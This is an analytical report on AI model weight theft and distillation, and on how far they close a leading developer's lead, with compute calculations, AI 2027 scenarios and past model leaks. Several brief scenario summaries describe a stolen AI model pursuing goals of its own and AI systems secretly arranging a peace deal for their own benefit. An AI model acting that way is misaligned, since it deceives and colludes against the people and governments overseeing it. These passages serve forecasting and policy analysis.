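On CursorBench, Composer 2 also beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). But CursorBench tests the kind of work the company does, in the software environment where the model trained. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored less than one point above the figure Moonshot reported for its own model. Further training made a good general model excellent at specialized work, which is easier than making it better at everything.

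It also took a lot of compute. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). He said this after users discovered the Chinese base model, so he had a reason to stress his company's share. If he is right, Cursor added about three times as much training as it inherited. The thief in the worked example adds 0.8 times as much training as it inherited in its first cycle and reaches Cursor's ratio only in the second.

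The reinforcement learning needed training environments as well as chips. Cursor trained its model in complete virtual computers connected to a copy of the company's product, with hundreds of thousands running at once in each cluster. A thief would have to build or steal something comparable for every kind of work it wanted the model to learn.

Further training still improved Kimi after this. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base and used 85% of the total compute for its own training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15% is the base model's share, Cursor's training used nearly six times as much compute as training the base model did. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose to 79.8. New methods and 25 times as many synthetic tasks also contributed, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of compute alone.

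Then Cursor gained access to the Colossus 2 data centre and stopped building on Kimi. With SpaceXAI, Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the total compute. This fits Liew and Kato's result that an inherited model helps most when a developer has little compute to add.

This pattern would change how the lead recovers in the worked example. Suppose the thief, with 0.8 units of new compute, builds on the stolen model, while the leader, with 4 units, does better by training from scratch. After one cycle the leader's model has 4 units of training and the thief's has 1.8, so the leader has regained half of its lead. In the next cycle both sides have enough compute to train from scratch, and the leader regains the rest. The thief does better in the first cycle than in the original example but loses the benefit of the theft sooner.

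### Using the stolen model as a teacher

A thief can also use the stolen model to train another one without changing the stolen weights. The stolen model can write exercises and solutions, remove errors from other data, and grade the new model's work.

Producing the data takes little compute. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. A very large model that used a trillion parameters at a time would need about 8 × 10²³ operations to write 400 billion tokens, less than 1% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Even if the chips ran at only 4% of their peak speed, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could do this in about three days. Difficult tasks take much more compute because of the failed attempts.

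The thief can give the student any design, which is the main way to avoid an architecture that suits someone else's hardware. But the student performs worse than the stolen model, especially if it has to be small. DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to train several smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI lists their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

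| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps most of R1's score on MATH but very little of its scientific knowledge, as measured by GPQA. Each GPQA question has four answer choices, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The 32-billion-parameter model keeps about four fifths of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest model keeps about a fifth. A thief who judged a small copy by its mathematics scores alone would badly overrate it.

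These students learned from text. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can also see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, which gives the student much more information than the single token the teacher outputs. Cursor used these probabilities to train an addition to Composer 2 that makes it run faster. A customer of a closed model normally can't train a student this way, because the developer doesn't reveal all the probabilities.

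### What distillation has achieved so far

Distillation from closed models is a weaker form of copying than weight theft, but developers have used it on a large scale, so there is some evidence of its effects. Epoch AI guesses from a handful of cases that it reduces the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

How much distillation reduces the compute needed varies widely between tests. On GPQA, Qwen models distilled from R1 did as well as models with several times their pretraining compute. On MATH, they matched models with hundreds of times their compute or more. Epoch AI therefore looks for cases that cover a wider range of skills. The American research model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training data. Distillation was only one of several methods behind that result, so it reduced the data needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's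 "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the small models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

If rebuilding a stolen model took three to six times less compute, a thief would have enough to rebuild it in the thief's own architecture. In the worked example, this would take 0.17 to 0.33 units, or one fifth to two fifths of the thief's compute in the first cycle. The leader would then regain 70% to 76% of its lead in that cycle instead of 63%. This assumes that the rebuilt model is as good as the original, which is doubtful given the scores above.

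In 2026 the leading American developers accused Chinese companies of obtaining such savings by deception. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models, and in June it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more. SCSP, a Washington policy group, compiled Anthropic's counts in its October report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

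| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the February cases alone produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 23 to 62 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. But Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, so a developer may gain little from the hundredth billion unless it covers new skills.

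In their September warning, quoted by CyberScoop, the American security agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". A machine-written summary from Caixin Global (2026) lists the agencies' allegations by company, including that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek's claim to have needed very little compute was false because it used distilled data for R1.

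A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the charges unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

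The technique is common. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection, and Meta openly described using it for a model released in August. Nvidia sells chips to the developers whom restrictions would hurt, so it is no more neutral than Anthropic. The American complaint is mainly about access. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regard the practice as a breach of their terms of service, because the aim was to train competing models.

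None of this establishes how much distillation has shortened the American lead. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders lack the model, the data and the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. Its best indirect argument is that well-funded companies wouldn't go to such trouble for nothing, which suggests that distillation helps but not how much. Chinese models are closest to American ones in science and programming, which are probably the easiest skills to distil, but a company short of compute might choose to work on those skills anyway.

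In July 2026, Anthropic's Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). At G = 10, losing six to nine months corresponds to a 3.2- to 5.6-fold gain in the followers' effective compute. This agrees well with Epoch AI's "several-fold" estimate, although Chhabra may have reached the figure by similar reasoning, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls.

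In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks Washington overrates the effect. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards the work on groups of cooperating agents as Moonshot's own. He thinks stopping the fraudulent campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. This is compatible with a threefold gain, which would be large but would still leave most of the work to the follower's own engineers.

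The capability gap has also fluctuated. A chart in the SCSP report, based on Epoch AI's index, shows the American lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then growing to about 9 by November. American agencies say industrial-scale distillation was under way throughout the period when the lead was growing, so access to the leader's outputs didn't prevent the leader from pulling away again. More recently, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 was 5 points.

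### Stolen weights and copied outputs

A thief who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, including skills the thief never thought to ask about. Distillation transfers only what the thief's questions cover, which may be one reason distilled copies look better on popular tests than in general use. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke carefully of models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

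A thief who has the weights also bypasses the leader's defences against distillation. Developers hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and Chhabra says Anthropic shuts down millions of suspicious accounts a week. Withholding a model from sale also stops distillation, but it doesn't protect the model from theft.

Stolen weights become outdated, but a follower that distils can learn from each new model the leader releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a follower never has the leader's best model, but it can always learn from a fairly recent one.

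The record of distillation is a poor guide to what happens after a theft, because the measured lags of three to nine months already include its benefit. Distillation shortens the lead both before and after a theft. It would slow the leader's recovery only if the stolen model helped the thief learn more from the leader's later models, for example by grading their answers or choosing better questions to ask them.

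A leader that stopped distillation after the theft might end up further ahead than before, and its lead could double by Chhabra's figures. But the leader would probably have to stop selling its best models or vet its customers far more strictly, which would reduce its revenue.

### Letting the leader pay for the next model

The closure argument doesn't require theft. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps to train GPT-7, which helps to train GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. On this view, AI that improves AI doesn't secure the leader's position, because rivals can also use each new model.

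The leader can respond by keeping its best models for internal use and selling only weaker or narrower models, or the products its best models make. If running AI systems as researchers takes a lot of compute, the leader can also limit how much outsiders may buy. A thief who has the weights can get around both restrictions, so the argument is strongest after a theft.

Even then, the thief has to pay for the newest model, which costs more than the skipped ones combined. If each generation costs five times as much as the last and GPT-6 cost 1 unit, GPT-7 costs 5, GPT-8 costs 25 and GPT-9 costs 125. A thief that skips GPT-7 and GPT-8 saves 30 of the 155 units, or 19%. If costs only double each time, it saves 6 of 14, or 43%. Skipping generations saves the largest share when costs grow slowly, which is also when a robbed leader recovers most slowly. These figures leave out the cost of the experiments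 behind each model. The thief avoids that cost for the models it skips, but it also misses what the leader's staff learned from the experiments, unless the stolen model can supply it.

Stealing GPT-8 doesn't put the thief ahead, because the leader still has the model and can use it to train GPT-9, with more chips and the people who built GPT-8. To get ahead, the thief has to finish its next model first or build a better one with fewer chips. It could do so if the leader stopped training or used most of its chips to serve customers, or if the thief found a much better method. If their methods are equally good, the thief needs more training compute than the leader. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips wouldn't have that even if it doubled the share it uses for training.

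## When the stolen model does AI research

The claim that theft closes the gap is strongest when the stolen model can do AI research. The benefit of the stolen training fades after a few cycles, but a model that finds better training methods also speeds up the thief's progress, and the effect of that speedup grows every month.

Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the theft of a superhuman automated researcher, the last step before superintelligence, would erase the American lead "at the worst possible moment". Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Such a researcher may be near. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They added that it is hard to predict how much this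 would speed up progress.

### What the multiplier measures

The first research model in *AI 2027* has an AI R&D multiplier of 1.5, meaning that the leader makes as much progress on methods in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes into account the time experiments take to run, as well as the thinking and programming. It leaves out progress from additional compute, which *AI 2027* puts at about half of normal progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

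A multiplier measures how many times faster a developer does research with AI than it would without AI. If two developers both have a multiplier of 5, the one that would be slower without AI is still slower with it.

Suppose a thief's own models multiply its research speed by 1.5 and the stolen model multiplies it by 5. In a year with the stolen model, the thief does five years' worth of unaided research instead of one and a half. If the leader had already been working at a multiplier of 5, its lead would have been growing quickly, partly because its multiplier was higher than the thief's, and the theft removes that difference.

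A thief who expects only one chance may do better to wait for a stronger research model. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider stealing the first model but wait and steal a later one with a multiplier of 3. For a thief with no useful research model of its own, six months with the first model would have added three months of research. Each month of using the later model yields 1.5 months more research than a month with the first, so the thief makes up for a six-month wait in two months.

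### Why the leader gains more from the same model

The leader has the same model as the thief and more chips to run it on. Automated research needs chips to run copies of the model and to run the experiments the copies design. In *AI 2027*, the leader at one point uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies and 25% for experiments. A leader with five times the thief's chips can run five times as many copies and experiments.

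That doesn't make its research five times as fast, because the extra copies duplicate some work and the extra experiments are less promising than the first ones. The size of the leader's advantage depends on how quickly the returns from extra copies and experiments diminish. It can be calculated from an estimate in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a background paper for *AI 2027*. The paper considers a developer that has 30 times as many researchers, each as good as its best employee and working 30 times as fast, but no more chips. The AI Futures Project describes this as roughly 1,000 times as much top research labour. The paper estimates that progress on methods would be only about 25 times as fast.

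| Change | Effect on pace | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | × 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | × 3 | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best | × 2.5 | 53 |
| Copies share the same blind spots | × about 0.5 | 26 |

The first row is based on a guess that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would work at 40% of their present pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland extend this to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work, so their research would progress about 7 times as fast as it does now (30 × 22%).

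These figures also give a rough idea of how a thief would fare with the same model and fewer chips. If a tenth of the compute leaves 40% of the pace, the pace varies with the compute for experiments to the power 0.4. If 30 times as many researchers make progress three times as fast, it varies with the number of copies to the power 0.32. A thief has fewer chips for both, so when the compute ratio is R,

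thief's pace ÷ leader's pace = R^(−0.72)

| Compute ratio | Thief's pace with the same model | Months for the leader to regain a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 15 |
| 5 | 31% | 9 |
| 10 | 19% | 7 |

The last column covers the case in which each new model helps both sides' research in the same proportion. With R = 5, the thief then goes through the same stages as the leader at 31% of the speed. Six months after the theft, it is where the leader was after 1.9 months, so it is 4.1 months behind.

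The size of the multiplier doesn't affect this result. A better research model speeds up both sides, so the lead in months grows at the same rate as with a worse one, although each month of lead represents a larger gap in capability. This is the main weakness of the strongest form of the closure claim, because the stolen model speeds up the thief but had already sped up the leader.

Once the thief has the stolen model running, the leader's lead in months can't be longer than the time since the theft, because the leader passed the thief's present level at some point after the theft. A leader that had a six-month lead and trains a new model every three months therefore can't regain the whole lead within one cycle, however fast its research goes. In this calculation the theft also causes a lasting loss, since without it the lead would have kept growing and would have been six months longer at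 every later date.

The calculation probably overstates the leader's advantage because it leaves out leaks of methods. A thief that learns the leader's new methods soon after their discovery doesn't have to find them itself at 31% of the leader's speed.

### How far research labour can replace chips

The exponents above come from very thin evidence. In an informal Twitter poll of 185 people, the typical answer was that ten times the compute would make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18, and thought they would keep 60% of their pace with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because they expected researchers at leading developers to depend more on compute. If 60% is right, a thief with a fifth of the leader's chips works at 42% of the leader's pace instead of 31%, and the leader needs ten months instead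 of nine to regain a six-month lead.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made two other estimates of the 25-fold figure. One began with a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast. Their answers for overall progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Adjusting for the difference between overall progress and progress on methods, and for the quality of the researchers, brings this to 24. The close match with 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

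The other estimate found much less of a bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways in which very capable AI researchers could get more out of the same chips:

- checking every experiment for bugs before it starts, and stopping it as soon as the result is clear
- replacing large experiments with small ones where possible
- giving all the chips to the most promising project for a while, since fast programmers would never leave them idle
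- choosing better experiments in the first place

Multiplying their guesses for each item gave a 417-fold speedup. They set this figure aside because it felt too high and conflicted with the surveys. They had not found a specific mistake in it, so the estimate is still a reason to think 25 could be much too low.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* defends the general idea behind such high figures, that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. It points out that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better methods. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers found those methods while their supply of compute was growing rapidly. The record doesn't show what they would have found with a fixed supply.

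Critics think the bottleneck is tighter, and appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps become faster. If a fifth of the time a project takes can't be shortened, the project can go at most five times as fast. A 25-fold speedup requires shortening all but 4% of the time, including the time spent waiting for experiments. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists the multipliers the forecast needs, which rise from between 1.03 and 1.3 at the time of writing to 5, 25, 250 and finally 2,000.

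On this objection, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* suggests reading each milestone as describing the AI's weakest skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat humans at every research task, including whichever would otherwise hold up the rest. This reading addresses missing skills but not a shortage of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept the point about chips for programming, where they expect AI that writes code about 100 times as fast to make research only about five times as fast.

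The AI Futures Project has since published the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because it predicts smaller speedups before then. In the new model, better programming matters less and less as a project runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months of full research automation to a slowdown that lasts until more compute arrives. Lifland thinks the model may be too pessimistic in one respect, since developers with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

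If clever researchers need few experiments, running fewer experiments hurts the thief less. But the researchers are copies of the model, and the thief has chips for only a fifth as many as the leader. The thief would stay level with the leader only if extra experiments and extra copies were both nearly worthless beyond the number it can run.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leader has 20% of the world's AI compute by August 2027 and the thief has 10%.

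| Date | Leader's multiplier | Thief's lag |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| January 2027, just before the theft | 3 | – |
| June 2027 | 10 | – |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 2 months |
| November 2027 | – | 3 months |

In August, the thief's multiplier is 10. If methods supply half of normal progress, the two multipliers give overall speeds of about 13 and 5.5 times normal, consistent with the scenario, where the thief moves at half the leader's pace. In the scenario, the thief is slower mainly because it is short of compute, and the gap is expected to grow. At half the pace, the thief would need at least four months to reach the leader's August level, although it is only two months behind in the usual sense.

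For a compute ratio of 2, the formula above gives similar lags of 2.4 months in August and 3.5 months in November. This only checks consistency, since the same group supplied the figures for both, but it suggests that the scenario doesn't depend on a hidden assumption about the theft. The thief does have another advantage, a spy who keeps passing on the leader's methods until August.

The leader has not regained its six-month lead by November, nine months and at least two major new models after the theft. The rebuilding claim is therefore false in this scenario if the lead is measured in months, although the lead has more than returned if it is measured by the research behind it. Six months at a multiplier of 1.5 equals nine months of unaided research. The two months before August, when the multiplier rose from 10 to 25, were worth between 20 and 50 months of unaided research, and the three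 months before November were worth at least 75 months, or more than six years.

The scenario's compute ratio is low by present standards, and a ratio of ten fits the known Chinese developers better. At that ratio, the formula puts the thief almost five months behind after six months.

The group later published a scenario in which the thief does overtake the leader. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, three American companies are within about a month of each other in early 2027, and China is more than six months behind. China steals one American research model early in the year and a much better one in October. The American government then finds that the better model is probably pursuing goals of its own, and orders its developer to shut it down. Chinese researchers use their copy for a few weeks before freezing it as a precaution. By then they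 have used it to train their own model to nearly the same level, and in early November China takes the lead for the first time.

China gets ahead in this story because the leader stops using its best model. The theft makes that decision far more damaging, since a rival now has the same model. But the story is poor evidence that a thief with less compute could overtake a leader that kept using its best model.

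### Why the leader may race even when it is far ahead

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, has described a simpler case. The leader has a model that can automate 90% of the tasks in AI research. The leader needs four months to build a much better model and another four to build a superintelligent one. The thief steals the same model but has a fifth of the leader's compute, so each step takes it 20 months. The leader finishes after 8 months and the thief after 40, a lead of 32 months. Without the theft, the thief would first have needed 18 months to match the leader's current model, so it would have finished after 58 months and the lead would have been 50 months.

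The theft therefore shortens the leader's lead by 18 months but still leaves it far longer than any that exists today. This estimate depends on Levin's assumption that a fifth of the compute means a fifth of the pace. If the thief works at 31% of the leader's pace, as in the table above, it needs about 25 months for both steps. The lead is then about 17 months with the theft and 35 without.

Levin's main concern is that neither side knows these numbers. The leader's 80% range for each of its own steps is 2 to 8 months. It knows less about the thief, whose steps it expects to take 5 to 80 months each. The thief expects each of its own steps to take 10 to 40 months and each of the leader's to take 1 to 16.

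Levin then treats some of these single-step ranges as if they covered both steps. For example, he has the leader believe that the thief could reach superintelligence in 5 to 80 months, but that range covers only the first step. The next table gives totals for both steps, calculated by adding the low ends of the ranges together and the high ends together. This makes the totals too wide unless both steps turn out fast or slow together. Without a theft, the would-be thief also needs 12 to 24 months to match the leader's current model.

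| Whose estimate | Leader finishes | Thief finishes after a theft | Thief finishes without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's | 4 to 16 months | 10 to 160 months | 22 to 184 months |
| Thief's | 2 to 32 months | 20 to 80 months | 32 to 104 months |

Levin's point still holds after the correction. After a theft, each side's estimates of when the leader and the thief will finish overlap, so each side can imagine the thief finishing first. Without a theft, the leader's two ranges are six months apart, and the thief's two ranges meet only at 32 months.

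The overlap exaggerates the danger in one way, because if the first step is easy, it is easy for both sides. A thief with a fifth of the compute and equally good methods would still take five times as long. To win, the thief would need a better method, more chips than the leader knew about, or a leader that had slowed down. But the leader can't rule these out, and Levin supposes that each side regards coming second as not much better than extinction. If so, even a small chance of losing is enough to make the leader hurry.

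Neither side can prove that it is devoting, say, half of its compute to safety, so each has reason to assume the other isn't. In Levin's account, a leader that had kept its weights secure could have devoted more than half of its compute to safety and used the extra months to negotiate. The theft can take away these options even if the thief never comes close to winning.

### What still separates the two sides

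Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects thefts of this kind if very capable AI arrives soon. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he predicts that AI that speeds up research labour tenfold will be easy to steal, and that AI that outdoes top human experts will probably be stolen as well. He expects security to be good enough to prevent theft by the time AI is far beyond human ability. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, a tenfold speedup in research labour corresponds to a multiplier of about 4, because researchers who work ten times as fast with the same chips get 40% of the benefit.

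After such thefts, Greenblatt expects the two sides to differ mainly in how much compute they have, how long they take to adapt and how well they use the models. He considers compute the most important because the stolen models can help with the other two. He therefore wants export controls to cover chips that are good at running models as well as chips suited to large training runs. He also expects that the United States would steal the best Chinese models if China were ahead and kept its weights secret.

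His ranking agrees with the calculations above, though he gives no figures for it. A simulation suggests that adaptation time could still matter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to test Amodei's proposal that developers wait before using each new AI model in their own research. In the simulation, waiting 60 days delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

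A thief adapting a stolen model also keeps using its previous one, but that model may be six months or more behind, so each day of waiting sets it back more. However, it has to wait only once, not with every new model. A thief that needs two months to adapt might therefore lose a few months in all. That is a substantial handicap when the whole lead is three to nine months, but it doesn't keep growing as a shortage of compute does.

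### When a short lead could decide the contest

A lead decides the contest if the leader can turn it into an irreversible advantage before the thief reaches the same capability. That depends on how long the thief still needs, not on its measured lag. If the thief takes 3.2 times as long as the leader for everything after the theft, a leader that reaches superintelligence six months after the theft will be the only one to have it for another 13 months.

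| Months from the theft to the leader's superintelligence | Months alone with it, R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 13 | 26 |
| 12 | 7.8 | 26 | 51 |

The date of the theft matters as much as the compute ratio. A leader with five times the thief's compute has more than two years alone with superintelligence if the theft happened a year before the leader reached it, but little more than four months if it happened two months before. This supports Harjas's warning about the worst possible moment. Greenblatt's expectation matters for the same reason. If developers can protect their most advanced models, the last successful theft will come earlier and do less damage. In every case, the leader's time alone would be shorter if its later methods leaked.

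We can only guess whether four months would be enough. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks, and China's leader comes to fear that even a three-month lead could let the United States bring down his government. The argument for such fears is that each month would bring much more progress than it does now. If military technology advanced 100 times as fast as before, six months would bring fifty years of ordinary progress, and few armies could defend themselves against weapons fifty years more advanced than their own.

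Astral Codex Ten distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as compute, from limits on putting AI to work, such as the time it takes to build a factory. A leader could improve its software a great deal in four months without having time to produce many weapons. Short leads are therefore more likely to be decisive in cyberattacks, which need no factories, than in conventional war.

Progress might also run out before the leader can make use of it. *AI 2027* describes a field where unaided researchers would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years of work. A developer with a multiplier of 100 does that work in 18 to 37 days. A thief with a multiplier of 10 needs 6 to 12 months, so the leader reaches the limits five to eleven months before the thief. Once the thief reaches them too, the leader's only advantage is the number of copies it can run.

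Even in the scenario, the short lead doesn't win the contest. In the ending where the race continues, the leader is three months ahead in November 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Two years later, both countries are heavily armed with new weapons, and they sign a peace agreement that their AI systems have secretly arranged to benefit themselves. Because the AI systems prefer a deal to a fight, we can't tell from the story whether the leader could have won a fight.

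Forecasts of how quickly research AI would lead to superintelligence also vary widely. In 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated programming within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments hadn't intervened, more than two years later than in *AI 2027*. If the transition takes three years and the theft comes near its start, a leader with five times the compute has time to regain a six-month lead well before the end. If the transition takes less than a year, the leader may still reach superintelligence first, but with a shorter measured lead than it had before the theft.

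A lead can also be valuable for reasons other than defeating a rival. Anthropic describes a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 as "enormously advantageous", partly because it would help in talks with Chinese experts about AI safety. Harjas worries that a theft would leave the leading companies no time to work on making their systems safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the present lead is far too short for that anyway. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States could probably get only through an agreement with China.

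## What happened to leaders whose technology was taken

The calculations so far predict that a leader with more compute than the thief will pull ahead again, though often not within one training cycle. No theft of a leading AI model is publicly known, so there is no such case to test this prediction against. But smaller AI developers have lost control of their models, and thieves have taken technology from leading firms in many other industries. These cases differ in what the taker got, how much the taker could add to it, and whether the victim regained its margin.

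### Three AI models that got out

In October 2022, intruders copied the image model of NovelAI, a small company whose service draws anime-style pictures, and the files spread online. The intruders seem to have taken code as well as the model's weights. Anlatan, NovelAI's owner, complained in a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub that one user had twice distributed its "model and development code".

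Hobbyists had few chips for further training, but they could merge models by averaging the weights of networks with the same design. In the forum thread *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, the maker of another image model said that it was not based on the leaked weights but might contain them through a merge. The maker had forgotten which models were merged.

NovelAI had adapted the stolen model from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone could download. On November 15, 2023, thirteen months after the theft, the company released its third version, V3, trained on top of the newer public model SDXL. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous guide for users, described it as much better than the models people could then run at home. The company has since moved to a design of its own. Its latest model, V5, took 268,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips, according to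 NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, or about eleven days on a thousand chips. NovelAI eventually published the stolen model's weights itself, for non-commercial use.

NovelAI regained its lead, but the evidence for this is one enthusiast's judgement, and its competitors owned almost no compute. Some of V3's improvement also came from SDXL, which those competitors could use too. A rival with a thousand chips might well have kept up.

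Meta's language model LLaMA leaked a few months after NovelAI's model. Meta had released it in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that within days someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. In a letter that June, two US senators complained that anyone in the world could now use the model without oversight (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

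The people who built on LLaMA added very little training. Researchers at Stanford University, for example, turned its smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca in three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours. Meta reported using 82,432 chip-hours to train that smallest version. Alpaca followed instructions far better than LLaMA, but its makers had far too little compute to train a better LLaMA. Meta had enough, and it released Llama 2 in July 2023, less than five months after the leak. This time it let almost anyone, including companies, download the weights. Meta thus chose to give up exclusive control of the technology. It had not been the leader anyway, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the leak.

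The French developer Mistral lost little of its lead when one of its models leaked in January 2024, because the model was not its best. The model appeared on 4chan under the name Miqu. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, in most early tests, and that in some it beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold but had not released openly. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he said it was an old model and the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2 so that it could start working with its first customers quickly. Within a month of the leak, the company released Mistral Large, which in its own tests came second only to GPT-4 among models on general sale.

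Mistral's use of Llama 2 was legal, but it is closer than any of the leaks to what a well-equipped thief would do. The company started from someone else's weights to save time, then replaced the resulting model with its own. NovelAI likewise started from Stable Diffusion and later moved to its own V5 model, and Cursor made a similar move when it gained access to a much larger data centre. All three relied less on the inherited weights as they did more of their own training.

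The leaks are weak evidence about either claim. They confirm that a developer who keeps training moves ahead of people who only adapt its old model. But the closure claim is about a thief with substantial compute of its own, and nobody who took these models is known to have had that.

### A rival with its own factories

Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), left in 2009 and later went to work for Samsung, a Korean competitor with plenty of capacity. TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, sued him. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, according to *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a summary by the law firm TIPLO. The court also forbade him to disclose TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff,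 which Samsung could have used to recruit them.

Press accounts disagree about what the courts decided on Liang's earlier conduct. 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business* reports a ruling that Liang had revealed secrets, allowing Samsung to copy TSMC's process for making FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin. CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung* still calls the leak alleged, and TIPLO describes it as an accusation. The restrictions on Liang are certain, but how much his knowledge helped Samsung is inferred from the chips.

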